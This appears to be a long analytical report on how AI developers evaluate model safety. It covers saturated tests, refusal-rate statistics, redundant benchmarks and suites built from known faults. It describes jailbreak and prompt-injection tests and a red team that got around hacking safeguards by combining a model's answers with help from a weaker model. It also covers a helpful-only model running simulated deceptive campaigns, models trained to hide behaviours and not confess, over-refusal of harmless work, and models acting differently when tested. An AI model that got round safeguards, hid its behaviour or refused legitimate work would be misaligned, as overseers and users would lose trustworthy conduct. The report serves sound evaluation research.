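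METR, the outside evaluator, gave a second opinion after ten working days of access. It had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and ran a few tasks of its own. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most open-ended judgement, and METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity. However, METR relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including an interview with an employee.

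### A high score that Anthropic called inconclusive

Another of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can run a deceptive political campaign on social media. On a set of simulated platforms, the model tries either to suppress turnout for a candidate or to inflame divisions within a country. It has to get around account bans and rate limits. Staff use the helpful-only version because the released model refuses both tasks.

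On the hardest setting, Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1's scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier, for models that can run such an operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can win the trust of real people. Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and because Claude simulated its targets, so the test could not show whether the model would persuade a human being.

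The second reason is stronger. A model that can manipulate other models may not be able to manipulate people, and no score on this test could settle whether it can. Saturation prevents the test from measuring how far the model's ability extends, but it is not evidence that the ability falls below the threshold. If developers treated it as evidence, they would presume that every model that mastered a test was below the threshold. A developer can fairly call the result "inconclusive" as long as it then acts on the possibility that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test.

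### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into and move through. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes results on two of them. An early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a corporate network with 32 steps, in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six of ten. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

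The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. The range's network had been through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the range and that the institute expected it to remain unbeaten for some time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

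Zero Energy was useful even so. Its results supported a claim about GPT-5.6 Sol and were clear and alarming for its successors. But scores jumped from zero to full marks between one generation of models and the next, without warning. Partial marks for each stage of the attack might have given some warning.

The result also has limits that suggest what a harder range should include. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off OpenAI's safeguards, which is normal for a capability test. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Tests on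 actively defended networks may therefore be the ones where a low score can still rule out a dangerous capability.

### Three responses to a mastered test

The most cautious response is to treat the threshold as crossed and protect the model as if it were. Anthropic does this for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It applies real-time filters, controls who gets exemptions from them, pays outsiders who find ways around them and guards the model against theft. With those measures in place, the safety case no longer depends on a low score, and Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. Capability tests are easiest to retire in this situation, including SecureBio's DNA test, which Anthropic plans to drop for other reasons.

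The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Something else, such as account monitoring, has to catch the remaining 8.5%. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and got no complete exploit from that model alone. In four sessions it did get one by combining the model's harmless-looking answers with help from a weaker model.

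Caution also burdens legitimate users, since Fable 5.1 blocks some harmless security work. And the same question remains at the next level of capability, where Anthropic still has to show that its models cannot help create new kinds of biological weapons. To show that, it needs tests that the models fail.

A developer with the experts and the time can naturally recover such evidence by building a harder test, but new tests soon stop being useful. Firefox 147 was useful for less than five months. Zero Energy took longer than that to build, and the new models mastered it the first time they tried it. Tests that use fresh material may take less work to renew. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests in Anthropic's September card, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The drop could mean that the new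 problems are harder or that the model already knew the old ones, and a developer would need to find out which before relying on the lower score. CoBench could be renewed similarly, with problems that engineers have solved since the last version.

A developer can also make an old test harder by moving its pass mark, though this takes more care. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists used a model to write a protocol for rebuilding a virus, and experts counted the critical errors, out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 would be an important signal. In February, when the latest group averaged 6.6, it consulted experts and lowered the mark to 1.8, saying that the stricter mark better reflected the obstacles to carrying out such a protocol in a laboratory. In April, the group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old mark but missed the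 new one. Anthropic had changed the mark before that result, but the April card gives only the new mark, so its readers would not know that the model had met the original one.

When the safeguards are not ready and no harder test exists, the decision rests mainly on judgement. Judgement always plays some part, since somebody has to decide what a score means. For it to be the main basis for a decision, the question and pass mark need to be written down beforehand, people who answer yes and people who answer no need to get the same follow-up, and outsiders need enough access to disagree. It also helps to ask for predictions that can later turn out wrong. The February survey asked what Opus 4.6 could become within three months, so by May the company could have compared the answers with what the model was doing.

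## Refusal tests that models almost never fail

A refusal test on which every model scores near 100% can no longer rank models, but it can still show that a model's failure rate is below some limit or reveal a regression. How well it does either depends mostly on the number of prompts.

### What a perfect score rules out

If a model fails a fraction p of prompts, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect run, which is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 prompts with no failures, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. For a chatbot that receives a million harmful requests a month, those two limits correspond to up to 10,000 and 1,000 bad answers a month.

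Developers usually publish refusal scores by category, and a category can be small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, gives extremism scores of 94.3%, 92.5% and 90.6% for different models. These scores are consistent with three, four and five failures in 53 prompts. If the category is that small, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 5.5%, and only for requests like those in the test.

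### Catching a small rise in failures

Suppose models have long failed 0.2% of the prompts on a 500-prompt test, or one per run on average, and a new model's failure rate is 1%, or five per run. An alarm triggered by five or more failures would detect the increase in about 56% of runs. If the rate were still 0.2%, the alarm would go off in about 0.4% of runs.

| Prompts | Failures that trigger the alarm | Chance of catching the rise | Chance of a false alarm |
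|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 88% | 8% |
| 500 | 5 | 56% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 87% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 99% | 0.3% |

A developer who finds 56% too low can therefore accept more false alarms or write more prompts, and the second option works much better.

These figures assume that the developer knows the usual failure rate from many earlier runs. Comparing the new model with only one predecessor is less sensitive, which is reason enough to keep a long record of results on an unchanged test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) marks significant changes using an exact paired McNemar test, which considers only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If the old model failed one of 500 prompts and the new one fails that prompt and four others, the p-value is 12.5%, so the change would not count as significant. A significant result would require six new failures and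 no improvements.

Errors by the automatic grader can distort the failure count. If it wrongly marks 0.4% of safe answers as unsafe, the expected number of recorded failures on a normal run rises from one to three, and the five-failure alarm goes off falsely about 18% of the time. However, a person can check five flagged answers in a few minutes.

A near-perfect test also has little random noise. On 500 prompts, a fall from 99.8% to 97.8% raises the expected failures from 1 to 11, and the same alarm would detect it about 98.5% of the time. A fall from 80% to 78% raises them from 100 to 110, which is hard to distinguish from a random error of about 9. But the easy test has this advantage only if both scores fall by the same number of points. A general weakening of safety training would probably lower scores more on hard prompts, which the model was already close to failing. The easy test is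 better suited to detecting a change that breaks refusals of plain requests.

### OpenAI's switch to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI has been trying to move away from saturated refusal tests since at least April 2025. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, it reported results on a Standard set, on which recent models already did "very well", and a harder set called Challenging. In July it introduced Production Benchmarks, a set of multi-turn conversations that resemble real traffic.

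OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 17, 2025) gives results on both the Standard set and the new one for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses and acts online. The model scored between 98.8% and 100% in the eight Standard categories and between 80.3% and 98.9% in the eleven new ones.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 5, 2025) shows more clearly what the old set was missing. It compares o4-mini and GPT-4o with two models that anyone can download. The categories below cover requests for help with illegal activity.

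| Category and test set | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Violent, Production | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Non-violent, Standard | 100% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Non-violent, Production | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 57.3% |

Four models all had perfect Standard scores on violent requests, but their scores on the harder conversations differed by up to 21 points. The Standard results in that category would not have helped anyone choose between them on safety grounds.

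By November 12, OpenAI had dropped the old results from its cards, as it had said it would. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives only Production Benchmarks for text requests, and later cards mention the Standard set only to explain why a new one was needed. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI still runs the old set internally. If it has stopped, a decline on plain requests could go unnoticed by OpenAI as well as by outsiders. Performance on some healthcare quality measures did decline after health services stopped using them.

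According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company runs regression tests to check that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. It could easily use the Standard set as a regression test too.

A test can also stay in system cards mainly out of habit. OpenAI published Production Benchmarks results for GPT-5.2-Codex partly "for consistency with our general practice", although it would not deploy the coding model in a general chat application and did not believe the results reflected the model's real-world risk.

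### Scores on a test built from failures

OpenAI built Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. Many of the conversations are very long, and the earlier turns contain bad answers from past models. Choosing such difficult cases makes the test useful for improving models, but it changes what a score means.

Building a test from a model's failures biases it against that model. If two equally safe models, A and B, each fail 1% of requests but never the same ones, a test made entirely of A's failures would give A a score of 0% and B a score of 100%. Real selection is much less extreme, but the bias remains. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says was expected because the attacks were designed to get past earlier models. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist one attacker, OpenAI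 took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not contributed to Astra's training data.

The scores are not estimates of everyday failure rates either, as OpenAI repeats in each card. In March 2026 it tried to estimate those rates directly. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how staff took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. They estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with the harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 answers. GPT-5.1 Thinking had failed about one conversation in four in the harassment category of Production Benchmarks. The models are different, but most of a gap that large must come from the choice of conversations.

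OpenAI uses the traffic estimates mainly to check for regressions. Their weakness is that they require many conversations. If one conversation in 2,100 contains a violation, a sample of 500 would include at least one violation only about a fifth of the time.

The two kinds of measurement can even disagree about whether a model has improved. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 78.5% on the emotional reliance category, slightly below its predecessor's 81.2%, but OpenAI measured an improvement with high statistical confidence in early trials with real users. A model can plausibly get worse at long conversations that have already gone wrong while getting better at ordinary ones, and a developer would want to know about both changes.

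Production Benchmarks have also changed since OpenAI introduced them. In May 2026 the company merged the harassment category into the one for hate. By August, scores for the same model had moved a long way:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August card |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 82.7% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 87.8% | 84.4% |
| Gore | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 83.6% |

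The August card lists the model's May and June updates separately, so the differences probably come mostly from the test. OpenAI warns in the card that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards. Instead, it reruns several older models for each card and prints their new scores next to the latest model's. This allows a fair comparison while the older models are available, but it doesn't produce the long record of scores on fixed prompts that makes small regressions easy to detect.

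### Near-perfect tests that caught something

Models scored close to 100% from the start on OpenAI's tests of harmful requests that combine text and images. ChatGPT agent scored between 97.9% and 99.5% in all six categories in July 2025. Four months later, GPT-5.1 Thinking regressed in the self-harm category, scoring 93.6% compared with its predecessor's 97.6%, which meant the failure rate rose from 2.4% to 6.4%. OpenAI said it was working on the regression. The model scored 98% or more in the other five categories.

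Whether a test is saturated can also depend on which models are tested. In July, ChatGPT agent and o3 both scored above 98% in every category of OpenAI's version of StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test. In the November system card, the August version of GPT-5 Instant, which answers without long reasoning, scored 68.3%, the October version 85.0%, and GPT-5.1 Instant 97.6%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying prompts between the two cards, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, a developer who retired the test in July because its reasoning models scored so high might have missed a serious weakness in a widely used model. By the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI had replaced the test with attacks that adapt over several turns.

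In a similar case, OpenAI deprecated a prompt-injection test and a related one in September because recent models had saturated them. The prompt-injection test uses data from connected services such as email. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 56.1% on it, while the next three Instant models listed in the May 2026 card all scored at least 99%. The replacements, in which an automated attacker tries to mislead the model, are harder. But the old test could still distinguish a model less than a year old from its successors, which is a good reason to archive it.

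### Regressions on self-harm

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the ability to handle self-harm risks had declined. Anthropic disclosed this and other safety regressions in the card, but the researchers objected that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called the pattern "frontier-wide".

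For self-harm, the evidence from GPT-5.5 Instant is weak. The new model scored 87.8% in that category of Production Benchmarks, compared with 88.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI found no significant difference. The significant falls in the GPT-5.5 Instant system card were on gore, from 86.7% to 70.3%, and on sexual content, from 85.7% to 80.6%.

The August update to GPT-5.6 Sol provides clearer evidence. OpenAI has two self-harm tests. One grades the model's final answer in a fixed conversation, and the other grades every reply in a conversation with a simulated user. On the fixed conversations, the updated model scored 93.4%, close to its predecessor's 93.7%. In the simulated ones, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled. OpenAI reported that fall as statistically significant.

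OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that bad answers about self-harm had not increased in trials with real users. This is probably only slightly reassuring, because such trials could easily miss a real increase. In November 2025, OpenAI had explained that these answers are so rare, and the trials so small, that the measurements have wide error bars. The company said it would keep monitoring after launch and look into why the two kinds of result differed.

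### Anthropic's harmful-request tests

Anthropic's scores on harmful requests also became nearly perfect, rising from 98.43% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 99.78% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. If the prompts were equally hard, failures fell from 157 in 10,000 to 22. Anthropic added harder tests with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in September it reported worse results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on single-turn requests, which consist of one message.

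These results do not form a single series because Anthropic introduced harder prompts along the way. Someone who compared the September results with the 99.78% could mistake a harder test for a less safe model. The two 2025 scores are also weaker evidence of progress than they look. Anthropic reports the test in the Opus 4.5 card under the heading "Violative request evaluations", but the prompts, languages or grader can change while a heading stays the same. To establish a regression in Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would have to give it and its predecessor the same prompts and grade both the same way.

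Anthropic's test is worth keeping to detect increases in the failure rate because it is large, with tens of thousands of prompts per model in 2025. With 20,000 independent prompts, a failure rate of 0.22% produces about 44 failures, and a rise to 0.5% would produce about 100, far more than chance would explain. Repeating the same requests in several languages would reduce the effective number of prompts, but a rise that large would probably still be detectable.

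### An old bias test that Anthropic kept

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, is a public multiple-choice test about people from different social groups. Anthropic still reported BBQ results in September 2026. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer. For example, a question might describe a young woman and an old man at a bus stop and ask which was forgetful, and the right choice is that nobody can tell. The model has to give a specific answer in the disambiguated questions, where the text supplies it.

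On BBQ, a model that always chose "can't tell" would get every ambiguous question right and every disambiguated one wrong. BBQ can therefore detect excessive caution, which a test made up only of harmful requests would reward. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent scored lower than o3 on the disambiguated questions, and OpenAI found that most of the wrong answers were refusals to answer despite having enough information.

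OpenAI's published scores were not near the ceiling at the time. In August 2025, OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 82% | 95% |

Even so, OpenAI's bias sections for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May omit BBQ without explanation. Their only test measures whether a model's answers become more stereotyped when the user has a typically male or female name. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.0072, where lower is better. OpenAI did not consider the difference statistically meaningful. The name test is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it doesn't check whether a model refuses to draw a conclusion that the text supports.

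Anthropic gave BBQ its own heading in the November 2025 card, next to a test of political bias. One plausible reason to keep it is that the questions are public and fixed, so anyone can run them on any model and compare the results across developers and years. That isn't possible with OpenAI's conversations, which are private and change. But public questions are more likely to end up in training data, so a high score may show only that the model has seen them before.

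## Finding tests that duplicate one another

Anthropic's test of political bias, OpenAI's test with typically male and female names, and BBQ are all bias tests, so a developer who had all three might ask whether one is enough. That depends on what counts as a duplicate. Two tests can cover the same topic, rank models in the same order or catch the same faulty models, and a pair that matches in one of these ways may not match in the others.

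OpenAI's two self-harm tests, for example, share a topic, but only the one with simulated users detected the decline in the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests that rank models alike can also differ on the model that matters. Suppose two tests rank 50 models identically, but a 51st comes in the middle on one and last on the other. The rank correlation falls only to 0.97, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means reversed orders.

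A release test is meant to catch that 51st model, so the only good reason to remove a test as a duplicate is that it is redundant, meaning it catches no fault that the rest of the suite would miss. But topics and rankings are much easier to compare than faults, and most of the research is about rankings.

### Tests that share a label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* provides the broadest evidence on labels. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark by what its designers said it measured, using eleven labels such as reasoning, bias and refusal. It then dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores mostly reflected whether models had followed the answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, it computed the rank correlation between the models' scores on the two benchmarks.

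Many pairs of safety tests with the same label (refusal, safety detection or bias) had correlations near or below zero. Capability tests with the same label correlated more strongly, by 0.29 on average, but sharing a label made little difference. Excluding summarisation, a reasoning test correlated with a knowledge test about as strongly as with another reasoning test.

Whether two tests were scored the same way predicted their agreement better than whether they shared a label. When the team fitted both factors together, the coefficient was 0.53 for matching on whether a language model graded them and −0.06 for sharing a label. One multiple-choice refusal test's model rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with free answers. Similarly, a bias benchmark's gender questions agreed better with its own race questions than with another benchmark's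 gender questions, by 0.72 on average.

This doesn't show that the safety tests are bad, since refusal may well be several different skills. Random error also lowers correlations, and it would probably lower them more for a developer comparing its own recent models, whose scores are close together. Old models do not explain the gap in agreement between capability and safety tests, which was 0.38 among models released from October 2024 onwards and 0.21 among earlier ones.

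A developer who merged tests by label would therefore be averaging conflicting scores. The risk is greatest with tests of refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Both were scored so that higher is better, and their average correlation was −0.42, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A single "refusal" score that pooled the two could stay the same while a model became much too cautious.

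Tests of agents also give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot danger in records of what agents did, InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's good score may partly reflect incompetence.

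Their study also shows that correlations based on a handful of models are unreliable. Across seven models, AgentHarm and the R-Judge measure of recognising harmless records had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A developer who checks for duplicates using its last seven releases could easily find a strong relationship where none exists.

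Tests that score nearly the same behaviour tend to agree. AgentHarm and a set of jailbreak prompts both measure compliance with harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after allowing for general knowledge. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found such clear agreement among three jailbreak tests that it averaged their scores. The average is sensible for ranking models, but the tests use different attacks. One uses prompts that people wrote, another has a language model devise the attacks, and the third adds a string of characters found by optimisation. If a developer fixed a weakness to one kind of attack but not the other two, the average would partly hide this.

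### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose a single number for how many independent signals a set of scores contains. They call it effective dimensionality, or ED, and compute it from a table with a row for each question, a column for each model, and a 1 or 0 for pass or fail. They subtract each question's average pass rate from its row, so that only differences between models remain. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, then breaks the table into separate patterns of variation with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and

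ED = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

If one pattern accounts for all the variation, ED is 1. If K patterns share it equally, ED is K.

In a small example, four models answer three questions. Only models 1 and 2 pass the first two questions, and only models 1 and 3 pass the third. After the subtraction, the first two rows are identical and the third is uncorrelated with them. The squared strengths are 2 and 1, so ED is 3² / (2² + 1²) = 1.8. The three questions count as slightly fewer than two signals because the first two duplicate each other.

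Sha and Zhao applied this to 22 benchmarks. Scoring answers only as pass or fail inflates the figure, so they also give a rough corrected estimate.

| Benchmark | Rows × models | ED | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (practical coding) | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 16 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 4 |
| LiveBench (general) | 494 × 195 | 5.9 | 3 |
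| Open LLM Leaderboard (totals of six benchmarks) | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (use of software tools) | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 1 |

The function-calling benchmark has 20 categories, but a single pattern accounts for 81% of the variation between models. BigCodeBench has only one label but by far the most variety, which is further evidence against using labels to judge overlap.

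Even the corrected figures are too high to read as a count of skills, because noise raises them. A model's luck on particular questions creates many weak patterns, and each adds a little to ED. A table of coin flips with T questions and N models would have an ED of about TN / (T + N). At BigCodeBench's size that is 135, more than four times the real benchmark's ED.

To see how many of BigCodeBench's patterns were real, Sha and Zhao shuffled the results 100 times. They found eight patterns stronger than those in 95% of the shuffled tables. When they split the models into random halves, only the strongest pattern recurred clearly, and the next strongest recurred less clearly. They estimate that two or three patterns are reproducible, a tenth or less of the raw figure.

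ED also depends on which models are in the table. BigCodeBench's ED falls from 29 to 7 with only ten models, and MMLU-Pro's is 6.8 in a table of 47 models but 20.8 in a version with 118. Before a benchmark is retired on this basis, Sha and Zhao recommend running the shuffling test, confirming that adding models no longer changes the ED, and comparing EDs at equal table sizes.

Sha and Zhao's clearest case of duplication is on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Two of them, MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, have a rank correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models, and between 0.88 and 0.97 in each of seven subgroups. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the leaderboard's ED by less than 0.02. Sha and Zhao conclude that one benchmark in such a pair "can be retired without information loss".

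That is hard to accept given their own figures. When they removed MMLU-Pro from the average, the top model fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Some of the movement comes from giving the other five benchmarks more weight, but a developer who cares about one particular model would still see this as a loss.

A worse problem for a safety suite is that ED gives no weight to any question that every model so far has passed. The question's row is all zeros after the subtraction, so removing it doesn't change ED. The method would therefore mark every refusal prompt that no model has yet failed as adding nothing, including those that could reveal a regression. Sha and Zhao acknowledge the underlying limit, which is that two questions may test different abilities that happen to rise and fall together in current models.

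### Safety scores that follow general capability

A safety test can also duplicate tests outside the safety suite. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of twelve capability benchmarks that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then computed the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

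| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising right and wrong) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (knowledge useful for biological weapons) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely follow general capability, so a developer could present a bigger model as a safer one. They called this "safetywashing". One half of BBQ largely follows general capability and the other does not, so a single BBQ score would hide the difference.

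Later studies suggest that the result depends on how a test is scored and which models take it. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, when they scored models on both dangerous and harmless records. When they scored models on the harmless records alone, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 for their first nine models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. That fits a distinction Ren and colleagues tentatively drew between tests of what a model knows about ethics and tests of how it behaves.

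The more recent comparison of 56 benchmarks partly supports the original finding. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with safety tests under other labels, but the average size of the correlation differed by only 0.04.

If a score mostly follows capability, it is poor evidence that a developer has made progress on safety in particular. The test may still be worth running, because even with a correlation of 0.81 across 26 models, a new model could still become more capable and less truthful, and a developer would want to know.

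WMDP is a better example. Its scores have a correlation of -0.88 with general capability, so it adds very little to a ranking of models. But on a capability test, it matters whether a model's score is below a limit, not where the model ranks. Sha and Zhao advise keeping tests with strong negative correlations because such tests complement each other. WMDP's correlation, however, is negative only because Ren and colleagues counted dangerous knowledge as a bad result. If they had counted it as a good one, the correlation would be 0.88, close to the 0.9 at which Sha and Zhao's procedure flags a pair as possibly redundant.

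### Keeping the tests that catch known faults

To compare tests by the faults they catch, a developer needs a list of models with known faults and a record of which tests raised an alarm on each. Suppose there are six such models and five tests:

| Test | Faulty models it catches |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2 |
| C | 3, 4 |
| D | 5 |
| E | 5, 6 |

A greedy reduction repeatedly keeps whichever test catches the most models that no kept test has caught yet. It starts with A, which catches three. Models 4, 5 and 6 remain, and E catches two of them, so it keeps E next. Only model 4 is left, and C catches it. The method drops B and D, and the three remaining tests still catch all six models.

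Suppose a seventh model has a new fault that only B would have caught. The reduced suite misses it even though the method worked correctly, because the method guarantees coverage only of the faults on the list. The case for choosing A over B was also weaker than it looked, since B, C and E would have covered the six models equally well and caught the seventh model's fault. Software engineers reduce their test suites in the same way and have measured how many faults the reduced suites miss.

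A developer can roughly estimate this loss by hiding one known fault at a time, reducing the suite using the other five, and checking whether the kept tests catch the hidden one. With model 4 hidden, A and E cover the other five faults, so the method drops C and misses model 4. With model 6 hidden, D and E are tied, and choosing D means missing model 6. The kept tests catch each of the other four when it is hidden. The method therefore misses one or two of the six hidden faults, depending on how the tie is broken, whereas it misses none when the suite is reduced using the full list. This estimate also assumes that future faults will resemble past ones.

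The table also shows catching a fault as certain, which it rarely is. In the earlier example, a 500-prompt refusal test with an alarm at five failures caught a fivefold rise in failures only 56% of the time. Two independent tests of that kind, both sensitive to the same fault, would catch it 81% of the time between them, so dropping one as a duplicate would lower the chance of catching it. Merging them into one test of 1,000 prompts with an alarm at seven failures would raise the chance to 87%, with about 40% fewer false alarms. When two tests catch the same faults, merging them is usually better than dropping one, unless the prompts are expensive to run.

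### Where a list of faulty models could come from

Developers already produce faulty models by accident. They reject some of the snapshots they test during training, and occasionally they withdraw a bad update after release, as OpenAI did with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. These models have realistic faults, and a developer that stored them could run every later test on them too.

A list of rejected snapshots will make the existing tests look better than they are, because a developer usually rejects a snapshot for failing one of them. The test that led to most of the rejections will look best. Faults that no test caught get onto the list only if users or staff notice them, so the withdrawn GPT-4o update would be an especially valuable entry.

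A developer can also train models to misbehave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this to compare tools for investigating models. Their study seems to be the closest published work to the comparison described here. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times under each of 13 tool set-ups, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

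In one set-up the agent could only chat with the model. In another it could also read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with the model.

| | Chat only | Chat and Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Anyone choosing by the overall rate would drop Petri and lose the set-up that found deference to users more than twice as often. The agent could chat with the model in both cases, so the summaries seem to have distracted the agent from animal welfare. Too many test results may distract human reviewers in the same way.

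Sheshadri and colleagues were looking for the most effective tools, not deciding which tests to retire, and an agent that investigates freely differs from a fixed set of prompts. In their results, tools that read a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. A developer that made all its faulty models with one training method could therefore end up keeping tests that detect traces of that method and retiring tests that detect the fault.

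## Tests that stopped measuring what they were built for

A test may need to be retired because its score no longer tracks what its designers wanted to measure, even if scores still have plenty of room to improve and the test duplicates nothing else in the suite. The model may have seen the answers, the grader may be wrong, the danger may have changed since the test was written, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

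The direction of a test's error matters as much as its size. On a capability test, a fault that lowers the score gives false reassurance, while one that raises it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. On a refusal test, these effects are reversed. The benchmark that OpenAI withdrew in February 2026 had some faults that raised scores and others that lowered them.

### The grading of SWE-bench Verified

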